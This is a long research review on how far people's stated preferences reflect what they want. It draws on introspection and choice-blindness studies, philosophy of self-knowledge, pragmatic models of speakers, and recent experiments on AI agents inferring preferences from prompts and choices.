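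An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows tested the theory more directly. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how intelligent she was, how much they liked her, and how sympathetic and flexible they thought she would be, then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. The readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the actual effects for intelligence, but between −0.31 and 0.14 for the other three ratings. The outsiders did about as well as the readers on every rating, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories. They proposed that an accurate report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than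 an outsider's guess.

The "actual effects" in that experiment were differences between group averages, which can't show that any particular reader was wrong. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, the average effect would be close to zero even if every reader described her own reaction correctly. Smith and Miller (1978) reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that readers had some access to what influenced them.

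Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question the stockings result too. Suppose shoppers examine the pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. They would end up with the pair on the right without considering its position. They would be right to say they were comparing quality, but wrong that the last pair was better. Newell and Shanks argue that a fair test of awareness should ask people about the information they actually used, soon after they used it, with questions sensitive enough to detect what they know. They think much of the evidence for unconscious influences fails these requirements.

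In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to, either while doing a task or immediately afterwards. They considered reports less reliable when people have to explain why they did something, describe information they never attended to, or generalise over many occasions. By this standard, "I was thinking that we could still win" is a better report than "I stay up because I'm competitive."

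Nisbett and Wilson did discuss some evidence about wants and feelings. In a study by Valins and Ray, people afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed steady. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than did people who thought the sounds were noise, but they didn't report being less afraid. In another study, people who had written essays against their own opinions changed those opinions, then reported that they had held the new ones all along.

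The snake study shows a gap between approach and reported fear, but that gap doesn't by itself show that the reports were wrong. Perhaps these people were just as frightened but thought they could cope better. The essay study shows that people can fail to notice that they have changed their minds, which matters if the gamer is describing what she wanted last year. It doesn't show that participants misreported their current opinions. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

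### Defending a choice one did not make

*Confabulation* is inventing a false account of one's own reasons or preferences without realizing it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found an apparent case of it in an experiment with 120 people. Participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

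According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to detect 87 per cent of the swaps between the face they had chosen and the one they had rejected, and 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment. The researchers called this failure *choice blindness*. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

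Choosing between two strangers' faces may not involve much of a preference. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral and political opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A concealed slip of paper then came away from the page, reversing two of the statements but leaving the participants' ratings unchanged. The experimenter asked participants to read these statements aloud and explain their answers.

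Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversals of general principles and 50 per cent of the reversals of current issues, including those they claimed only afterwards to have noticed. Sixty-nine per cent of people accepted at least one reversal, and three independent raters judged that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at spotting the change. Even when participants had chosen 1 or 9, they missed the reversal 31 per cent of the time.

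These participants did not notice that their answers had changed, but they had good evidence for the false answer because their own mark was next to the statement. The experimenter also read the new position back to them ("so you do agree that…?"). Most people in that situation would doubt their memory before they doubted the paper. Still, many went on to argue sincerely for the other side, which is hard to explain if they had a firm view and could easily tell what it was. Some may have had no settled view and constructed one each time.

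Evidence is mixed on whether choice blindness changes people's later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes earlier findings that people come to like the swapped-in option more. Swedish researchers had also reported changes in voting intentions, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found none in Argentina. Participants in the Argentine study were less confident about the altered answers even when they didn't notice the change, which the researchers took as a sign that they had unconsciously detected it.

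Another possibility is that people notice and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and showed them the wrong one in eight of 30 trials. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the swaps and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84 per cent and rarely picked pairs that hadn't been swapped.

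Participants could have worked out some of these swaps afterwards from memory. But when asked if they had noticed anything special, before the researchers explained anything, 30 of the 41 said that the pictures had changed. Their pupils also widened more when the wrong picture appeared, including in trials where they didn't mention it. Of the ten people who never reported a swap during the experiment, nine said they thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture they were shown. If they knew they hadn't chosen that picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

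Participants in this experiment had to pick the photograph they thought a competition had rated more beautiful, which is a less personal choice than a moral opinion. A smaller experiment in which 23 people chose the more attractive face also found that people noticed swaps without reporting them. Since people can notice a swap and say nothing, the original rates probably overstate how often people fail to notice. But neither experiment shows that the people in the Swedish park were pretending. Hall and colleagues had made it easy for participants to blame a misreading, and report that they seemed surprised when they learned of the trick.

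### Reported weights and estimated weights

Researchers who want to check someone's account of what matters to her need an independent estimate. They usually get it from many choices between options with the same attributes. Suppose the gamer is choosing between homes to rent, and each has a rating for size, kitchen quality, traffic and six other attributes. The simplest model says that she gives each home a total score:

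V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's rating on one attribute, and each w is the weight she gives that attribute. The model assumes that she usually picks the home with the higher score, with occasional errors that follow the Boltzmann rule. A computer searches for the weights that best explain her choices. If she nearly always takes the larger home, whatever its other qualities, the estimated weight on size will be high. The researchers compare the estimated weights with the ones she reports.

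Poor agreement could mean that she doesn't know her own weights, but it could also have other causes. If large homes always have good kitchens, we can't tell from her choices which of the two she cares about. If all the homes are equally quiet, traffic can't affect her choices, however much she hates it. The formula may also be wrong. If she looks only at size, weights estimated as if she were adding up nine scores may not reflect what matters to her.

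Random error lowers the correlation too, even for someone with excellent insight. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reports × reliability of estimates)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.51. The same difficulties arise with people who rate AI responses, where *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* lists mismatched measurement as an alternative to poor insight.

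Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to reduce these problems. Each participant made 100 choices, because simulations had shown that accurate estimates needed many. The researchers also allowed for simpler ways of choosing, such as using a single attribute or giving several attributes equal weight. Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum that earlier studies had assumed everyone used.

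People's reported weights agreed well with their estimated weights, with an average correlation per person of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44. In a student thesis on food choice, however, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9 per cent of people's top priorities matched the ones inferred from their choices. He had just 27 choices per person to estimate the influence of nine attributes, so the mismatch may be due more to poor estimates than to people not knowing their priorities.

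Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed each participant's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for accuracy. The outsiders' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore knew something the outsiders couldn't infer from the choices or common sense. That knowledge may have come from introspection, though the researchers don't rule out that participants relied on other knowledge about themselves.

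These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Here the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, showed them a table of named attributes, and then asked about those same attributes. Someone can know how much she cared about the kitchen without knowing whether its place in the table affected her. People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how much insight they thought they had didn't predict it, so a confident tone is not much help in deciding whom to believe.

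Even this evidence gives little support to the override claim, because the researchers used choices to decide which reports were accurate. If the gamer said that sleep mattered most to her but kept choosing games, the same method would count her report as wrong. The method can show that people know what guides their choices, but not that they know their values when their choices go against them, which are the only cases where the override claim matters.

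### Authority over one's own mind

When someone says what they want, people ordinarily believe them without asking for evidence. Philosophers call this presumption *first-person authority* and disagree about what justifies it.

Davidson's explanation, in *First Person Authority* (1984), starts from the difference between speaking and interpreting. The gamer's friend has to work out what she means by her words and may get it wrong. She doesn't have to interpret herself in that way, because what her words mean depends largely on how she regularly uses them. So if both of them know that she holds a sentence true, she is better placed to know what belief it expresses. This is a good reason to presume that she knows what she is saying. But it gives little support for the claim that she knows which of two outcomes she prefers, because she could understand the words "I'd rather sleep" perfectly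 and still be wrong about which she prefers.

Richard Moran offers a different explanation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about yourself. Moran argues that you can answer this way because it is up to you to settle, in light of your reasons, what you believe. He calls the resulting statement an *avowal*. To avow an attitude is to make up your mind and commit yourself to it. A patient might learn from her therapist that she resents her brother and accept this because the evidence is strong. But if she can't endorse the resentment, she can only report it, as she might report someone else's.

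Moran discusses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre that closely resembles the gamer's. A gambler has resolved to stop, but his record suggests that he will gamble again. He would be fooling himself if he ignored that record, but he would be evading the decision if he only predicted what he would do. Similarly, when the gamer says on Sunday that sleep matters more, she may be deciding what to care about, and her late nights don't prove that she hasn't decided.

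On this account, she is the authority on what she endorses, but her statement is weaker evidence of a preference she already had. If she makes up her mind when her friend asks, premise 1 fails. He also needs to know whether her decision will last until midnight, and her authority doesn't extend to that. The Swedish survey raises a further difficulty, because its participants gave reasons for the reversed statements and appeared to stand behind them, just as people do when they avow something. Moran could reply that they had first learned their supposed opinion from a piece of paper, as an observer would, but someone listening to them couldn't have told the difference.

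Other philosophers think the presumption is often mistaken. Eric Schwitzgebel, who worked on the moral dilemma experiments, argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people make gross errors even about their current experience. Many think they see a wide area in clear detail, until they try to identify a playing card at the edge of their vision. Someone who is wrong about their vision may still be right about wanting sleep, but Schwitzgebel has also argued that people know their trivial attitudes fairly well and are often ignorant of the values they care about most. On his view, having such a value largely consists in how one tends to act and react, which people rarely review before answering. If he is right, the gamer's late nights partly determine whether she values sleep, and her statement can't simply override them.

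Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people learn about their own judgments and decisions with the same faculty they use to interpret others, applied to their own behaviour, feelings, mental images and inner speech. When the gamer hears herself think "I really should sleep," she still has to interpret the thought, and she may mistake a phrase she picked up from others for her own wish. Morris and colleagues' finding that people have an advantage over outsiders doesn't refute him, because people can use their inner speech and feelings as evidence and outsiders can't. But the finding makes his theory less important in practice, since people who have to interpret themselves can still be the best available source of information about themselves.

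### Which reports to trust

The friend has the best reason to believe the gamer when she says which of several specific options she wants now, and she knows those options well. None of these experiments shows that people are generally wrong about such preferences. He should be more careful when her answer affects how she sees herself, so "I'd like to be in bed by now" is safer evidence than "I'm someone who puts health first." The review *Self-Knowledge* describes motives that lead to repression or suppression as the most commonly cited reason why people lack self-knowledge.

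A person's account of how much different things matter to her deserves trust if she has recently made many similar choices, noticed what she was weighing at the time, and is answering about those same considerations. A player may know how she trades an extra match against an hour's sleep because she has made that choice hundreds of times, but she has no comparable experience of trading sleep against a career as a professional.

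He should treat her explanations of why she stays up as hypotheses. "It's the only time I have to myself" may be true, but a stranger would guess the same. A note she made at midnight about what was on her mind would be better evidence than an explanation she gave on Sunday. If she wrote that she was dreading the next day's meeting, he would learn something he couldn't have guessed from her bedtimes.

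When he asks her again what she wants, he shouldn't first remind her of her last answer. If he says "You told me you'd rather sleep," she may defend that answer just because she believes she gave it. People in the Swedish park did the same with answers they had never given.

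## Models of truthful and cooperative speakers

For premise 3 of the argument for the override claim to hold, the gamer has to put her preference into words, and her listener has to understand those words correctly. Suppose she tells her friend, "Stop me at eleven." He still has to decide whether she means tonight or every night, and whether she would want the same on a Saturday.

A *literal listener* takes a speaker's words at their dictionary meaning. A *pragmatic listener* also considers why she chose those words. Researchers have built mathematical models of both and tested them on what people say. In most of these experiments, they told participants which preferences to express, so they had a correct answer to check the listener against. Because participants could look up what they were supposed to want, the results show only how well a listener can infer preferences from words.

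### What she could have said instead

The best-known model is the *Rational Speech Acts* framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners can read more into a remark if they assume that the speaker is cooperating with them. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three equations:

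- Literal listener: P_L0(w | u) ∝ L(u, w)
- Speaker: P_S1(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln P_L0(w | u)
- Pragmatic listener: P_L1(w | u) ∝ P_S1(u | w) × P(w)

Here w is a possible state of the world, u is what the speaker says, and L(u, w) is 1 if u is true in that state and 0 if it isn't. P(w) is the probability the listener gave that state before hearing u. The speaker's equation is the Boltzmann rule applied to a choice of words.

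Suppose the gamer says, "I want you to stop me on some nights," and her friend initially thinks it equally likely that she wants this every night or only on some. "Some nights" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener stays at 50 per cent. A pragmatic listener also considers what else she could have said. If she wanted him to stop her every night, "every night" would have left no doubt, and with β at 1 she would say that two times in three and "some nights" one time in three. If she wanted only some nights, "every night" would be false, so she would always say "some nights." Hearing "some nights" therefore makes the pragmatic listener 75 per cent confident that she doesn't mean every night. With β at 3, he would be 90 per cent confident.

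Truthfulness and helpfulness are both assumptions in the second equation. A literal listener who hears a false sentence gives the true state zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never says a false sentence. Among true sentences, she favours the one that leaves the listener with the least doubt about the true state.

Both assumptions require β to be positive, which serves the same purpose here as assuming that her reports are right more often than chance. If her friend set β to −1, he would conclude from "some nights" that she wanted him to stop her every night. He would then be treating her as the reversed gamer, a possibility he can't rule out from her words alone.

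### Instructions and descriptions

Someone who wants help may care more about what her listener does than about what he believes. Sumers and colleagues therefore modeled a speaker who tries to maximize the listener's reward.

They imagined a guide advising a tourist who picks mushrooms. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. The guide knows these values and the tourist doesn't. She can say one of two kinds of thing:

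- An *instruction* names a mushroom to take. A literal listener takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random.
- A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2." A literal listener then favours or avoids mushrooms with that feature.

The better choice depends on the *horizon*, H, which is the number of patches where the tourist will act on what she said. The guide can see only the first patch. Her utility averages what her words earn there with what they would earn, on average, in patches she can't see:

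U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

Suppose the first patch has three red mushrooms, one spotted, one plain and one striped. For three of the things she could say, the formula gives these average rewards per mushroom:

| What the guide says | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
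| "Green is worth 2" | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The remark about green is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the most helpful of the three for a tourist who will visit four patches. Similarly, the gamer might say "switch off the router" to a friend sitting next to her, and "I'm useless at work when I'm tired" to a friend who will look after her router for a month.

A pragmatic listener works backwards from the utterance to the values that would have made it a good thing to say. If he doesn't know how far ahead the speaker was thinking, he can infer that too, by adding up the possibilities:

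L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Here s is the patch in front of the speaker and listener, and w is now the set of feature values. The listener generalises cautiously from an instruction because it suggests that the speaker was thinking mainly of this patch, whereas he can apply a description more widely because it suggests that she was thinking further ahead.

### How the models did with real speakers

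Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus. Each tourist was visiting one, two or four patches. As the theory predicts, people mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more.

The researchers then passed the 2,772 utterances to simulated listeners and calculated how well each listener would choose in an average patch. A listener who knew all the values would earn 1.75.

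| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 |

The listener model that inferred the number of patches ahead did very slightly better than the one that was given it, because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. For example, a participant advising a tourist with four patches ahead might still have been thinking about the first.

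Almost all the benefit of pragmatic inference came from instructions, where it raised the reward by 0.42 on average. In 57 per cent of instructions, participants named a mushroom that wasn't the best overall, presumably because it was the best one in view. A literal listener keeps taking that mushroom wherever it appears, while a pragmatic listener works out what was good about it.

With descriptions, pragmatic inference *lowered* the reward by 0.07. The modelled speaker cares only about results, so she will exaggerate if that helps the tourist choose better, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. A pragmatic listener who expects this hears "spots are worth 1" and still thinks 2 is quite likely. But the participants almost always gave the true value, so believing them would have earned a higher reward. The researchers suggest adding a preference for truth to the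 speaker model.

The experiment somewhat favoured truthfulness because the researchers excluded people who gave a good feature a negative value, or a bad feature a positive one, on more than one of eight check questions. That would have removed careless or perverse speakers, but not people who only exaggerated.

### Preferences in free conversation

People don't usually express their preferences by choosing from a menu. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let 104 pairs of people chat freely while one taught the other which coloured shapes to collect. Sixty-three per cent of rounds contained praise or criticism, such as "not a good move," and 34 per cent contained descriptions. Only 6 per cent contained a statement of what the learner should have done. The teachers therefore mostly commented on choices the learner had already made, and the learner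 had to work out which feature of the choice they were praising or criticising.

A request can also leave the speaker's reasons unclear. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when the JetBlue flight is also the expensive one. Her choice alone could mean that she likes expensive flights, but her saying "JetBlue" rather than "the expensive one" suggests that she chose it for the airline. She may still prefer to pay less, other things being equal.

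Their model treats each remark as a mixture of the two kinds of evidence:

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ stands for her preferences and M for the flights on offer. The first term covers words she chose to get the right flight today, and the second covers words that describe what she likes in general. The researchers weighted the two terms equally.

They collected 2,568 remarks from 813 games in which one player had to book a flight for another, who had preferences over eight flight features. After each remark, they tested whether the model could pick the flight that best matched those preferences from new sets of three. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

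| Evidence used | Correct on new sets of flights |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the player meant | 52.8% |
| Only what the words say about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would give a score of 60.2 per cent, so the full model learned about that much. This result may overstate how much it would learn from typical games, because the researchers tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best.

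Players' statements about their preferences helped most in the early rounds, because people mention their strongest preferences first. After that they tend to repeat themselves, while each new flight request reveals something about all eight features. Likewise, the gamer's friend might learn a lot the first time she says that sleep comes first, but after that he might learn more from which nights she asks him to stop her.

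Statements and choices couldn't really conflict in this game, because players earned points by getting the flight they were supposed to want. So the result supports combining the two when they come from the same sincere request, but it doesn't help interpret someone who asks for one thing and does another.

### Mistaking a casual remark for a lesson

A pragmatic listener can misread a speaker by assuming that she chose her words more carefully than she did. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated a guide who considered only the patch in front of her. A listener who believed she was thinking further ahead generalised too much and did worse than one who took her words literally. Inferring how far ahead she was thinking reduced this risk.

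Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already studied a similar mistake in robots that learn from demonstrations. They used *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore has a reason to reveal it, and the robot has a reason to learn it from her actions.

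Suppose the robot knows that it may use the pavement and thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. A *literal* person just goes where she is going, and if grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take either route. A *pedagogic* person is trying to teach, so she always walks on the grass if it is allowed. If the robot sees someone use the pavement and assumes that she is literal, it should conclude that there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed, but if it assumes that she is teaching, it should be certain that grass is forbidden.

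Call the literal person H₀ and the teacher H₁. R₀ is the robot that responds best to H₀, R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁, and U is the payoff they share. Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four combinations in three lines:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching R₀ works at least as well as not trying to.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

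Together, the second and third lines show that reading a literal person as a teacher is never better than reading a teacher literally. The second line is an assumption about people, and it would be false for someone whose attempts to teach were more confusing than her ordinary behaviour. The first line also limits what we can conclude, since a robot that knows it has a teacher should treat her as one.

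Milli and Dragan checked the ranking on demonstrations from 60 people who moved around a grid with tiles in three colours, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Literal people earned points only for their own moves. Teachers also earned the points that a learner would score after watching them. The literal robot identified the dangerous colours significantly more accurately from teachers' demonstrations than the pedagogic robot did from literal people's demonstrations.

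The literal robot also did at least as well as the pedagogic one with people who *were* trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. This may be partly because not everyone in that group taught in the way the teaching model assumes. It described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. But the pedagogic robot still did better when the researchers simulated such a mixture, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

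A model that predicts behaviour better doesn't necessarily infer values better. Milli and Dragan construct an example with nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as its rival does, but is worse at inferring the hidden values. It is better at predicting behaviour that only one set of values could produce, which an observer would interpret correctly anyway, and worse at predicting ambiguous behaviour. Similarly, a friend could be very good at predicting what the gamer will say and still misinterpret her when her words are ambiguous.

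The theorem covers any game with a shared payoff, so it should apply to speech if its assumptions hold. The experimental result plausibly extends to speech too, but that is an inference. If the gamer says "stop me at eleven on work nights," a friend who treats this as a complete set of rules will conclude that she wants to play on at weekends, because a careful teacher would have mentioned weekends if she wanted to stop then too. The friend could be wrong, since she may have been thinking only about Monday.

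Pragmatic listeners beat the literal one in the mushroom experiment, which seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's findings. But the experiment's literal listener learned nothing about values from an instruction, whereas Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers values from behaviour without assuming that anyone is teaching. A closer comparison is between the pragmatic listeners that assumed one patch and four patches. The one that assumed four, and so inferred more from what people said, earned 0.91, against 0.83 for the other. Which assumption is safer in practice may depend on how far ahead people are thinking when they speak.

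### Useful falsehoods

A speaker can mislead her friend about her values even if she wants him to act in her interest. Suppose the gamer tells him, "I don't even like this game," because she knows he'll switch off the router more readily if he believes it. She gets the help she wants that night, but his false belief may later lead him to buy her the wrong birthday present.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) uses simulations to measure how exaggeration helps and harms a listener. Speakers who cared only about the listener's beliefs always told the truth. Speakers who cared only about his next action told the truth 33 per cent of the time. Their exaggerations raised his chance of choosing the best available option from 50 to 77 per cent, and his reward in the situation they were talking about from 0.54 to 1.18. But he did slightly worse across other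 situations, earning 0.49 instead of 0.54.

Real speakers seem to care about both truth and usefulness. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) designed a signalling game in which true statements could be unhelpful and false ones helpful. When the two goals conflicted, participants made a graded trade-off between them rather than always putting one first.

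The gamer's friend therefore has to estimate how much she cares about telling the truth and how much about getting the result she wants, rather than assume that she cares about only one. The balance may change with the occasion. She has more reason to exaggerate at midnight, when she wants him to act at once, than on Sunday afternoon, when she is telling him how to look after her in general.

### Polite answers

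Speakers also want to be kind and to look good. In Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, the running example is Bob, who has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. If it was terrible, she can't be both honest and kind. A listener who knows this has to infer her opinion and her motives together:

P(s, φ | w) ∝ P(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

In this equation, s is what Ann really thinks, φ is how much she cares about informing Bob rather than pleasing him, and w is what she says.

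The gamer's friend might write her an app that blocks games at eleven and ask what she thinks of it. Suppose he starts out 50 per cent confident that she likes it, and assumes that half the people in her position would answer honestly and half would praise it regardless. If she says "It's great," his confidence should rise only to 67 per cent. If she says "It's terrible," he can be certain that she dislikes it, because nobody trying to please him would say that.

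Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people which of eight phrases, such as "It was good," Ann would use when she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the poem was bad and she wanted to be both, people favoured indirect phrases such as "It wasn't terrible." The model could explain this only if Ann had a third goal, for Bob to see that she cared about honesty and kindness. On a measure that penalises extra flexibility, the model with all three goals did at least 50,000 times better than any version that left one out.

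Participants were predicting a fictional character's words and knew what she was trying to do, so the experiment doesn't show how often people distort their answers. But it complicates the friend's inference about the app. The model predicts that someone who wants to *look* honest will be more negative than someone who is simply being honest, so "It's terrible" could come from a gamer who mildly dislikes the app and wants the friend to think she is blunt.

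### Systems that ask

Each guide in the mushroom experiment could say only one thing to each tourist. In a conversation, a listener who isn't sure what someone meant can ask, and researchers now train language models to ask too. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes one method that simulates conversations with artificial users, scores possible questions by how accurate the final answer is, and trains the model to ask only when it needs to. However, the paper reports that clarifying questions are still rare in practice.

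Most of that work deals with ambiguous requests for information. *Let Me Clarify* instead uses questions to learn what someone means by a *soft attribute*, a description whose meaning depends on the person's preferences. If the gamer asks for "a relaxing evening," an assistant would have to find out whether a ranked match counts.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) presents CLIPR, a system that learns a person's preferences through conversation and stores them as a set of rules. It distinguishes the action a person would prefer from others that also satisfy the request. If the gamer asked for something to do after dinner, a two-hour tournament and a short game might both qualify, but a rule like "nothing long on work nights" would exclude the tournament.

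CLIPR assumes that people's preferences stay stable for as long as they use the system. This is reasonable for a gamer's dislike of long games, but riskier when people construct their preferences in response to a question, because the system could then store as a rule something the gamer first thought of when answering.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether asking questions helps language models identify the true goals behind a person's plan. Many of the questions were about mismatches between the plan and the robot's own goals, and fewer than a fifth of those from one model, Qwen, were purely about clarifying goals. Another language model, DeepSeek, answered the questions after the researchers told it the person's goals.

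Simulated answers make such experiments much cheaper to run, but they also make the listener's task easier. A simulated user has definite goals before anyone asks, can consult them whenever it answers, and has no reason to exaggerate or be polite unless the researchers give it one. The gamer may have to work out what she wants while she answers, and she may also want her friend to think well of her.

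## Stated priorities and the choices they are meant to predict

In the experiments with mushrooms and flights, speakers could look up what they were supposed to want, but people who instruct an AI system can't. The gamer may not know which evenings she would want her friend to cut short, in which case premise 2 fails. Or she may know at once when he describes a particular evening but be unable to write a rule that covers them all, in which case premise 3 fails. Either way, her friend would get a bad instruction and couldn't tell from it alone which premise had failed.

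An accurate instruction can also be too general to help much with the particular cases it has to settle. Several recent experiments with AI systems test how well people's general instructions and priorities predict their choices.

### Telling an agent how to gamble

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries with money at stake. The subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. They had good reason to write the prompt carefully, because AI agents made three of the four sets of choices from which the researchers might draw the bonus.

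The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each subject and had it predict the 13 new choices.

| What the agent had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between prompts and choices is statistically clear, but it amounts to less than half a question in 13. With no information, the agent got 65 per cent right. A prompt added six points to that and the choices added nine, so the gap looks larger as a share of the improvement. Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistencies. A standard economic model of risk-taking fitted to the same 13 choices scored 75 per cent, so the agent probably used them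 well.

Attitudes to risk do not seem especially hard to put into words, because the prompts that Claude wrote predicted about as well as the choices they came from. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for people's. Claude also wrote more about "expected value" than people did, and less about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. Prompts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted no better than people's own.

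Ellis and Huang conclude that their subjects had difficulty articulating their preferences. But the result would look the same if the subjects didn't know their preferences well. Claude described a pattern in 13 choices, and a subject may never have noticed that pattern in herself. Researchers could test this by hiding people's choices, showing them several descriptions and asking which one fits. Someone who picked the accurate description would have known her preferences but had trouble putting them into words.

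The gap was widest among people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone may prefer £30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £40 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, which shouldn't change her preference according to the theory. For subjects who showed no reversals of this kind, prompts and choices were about equally accurate. With each reversal, up to a maximum of four, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for prompts and 2.6 points lower for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts to describe.

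Subjects also had to decide whether an agent should get their prompt or their choices. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of subjects and prompts for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Among subjects without a tie, 56 per cent picked the better option, which is not reliably better than guessing. So if the gamer insists that her instructions describe her better than her record does, her friend shouldn't put much weight on her confidence.

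AI models differ in how they handle conflicts between the prompt and the choices. The researchers gave an agent both, and looked at cases where each alone would have led to a different prediction. Claude followed the prompt in 67 per cent of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. We can estimate how often Claude should have followed it. Conflicts made up 25 per cent of Claude's cases, and exactly one prediction was right in each. Since predictions from the choices were three percentage points more accurate overall, they must have been right in about 56 per cent of conflicts, and those from the prompts in about 44 per cent. This is a weak reason to favour the choices.

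### What people ask of AI models and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tests general priorities using PRISM, the collection of rated AI conversations in which other researchers found inconsistent ratings. The analysis covers 1,396 participants, who said how important it was that an AI model's responses were factual, safe, creative and so on, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening request, so the researchers could compare different responses to the same person's request.

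Almost everyone says that helpfulness and factual accuracy are important (the averages were 90 and 89 out of 100). The researchers therefore measured how far each of a person's seven scores was above or below her own average. They then estimated, for each attribute,

weight in ratings = β + γ × stated importance

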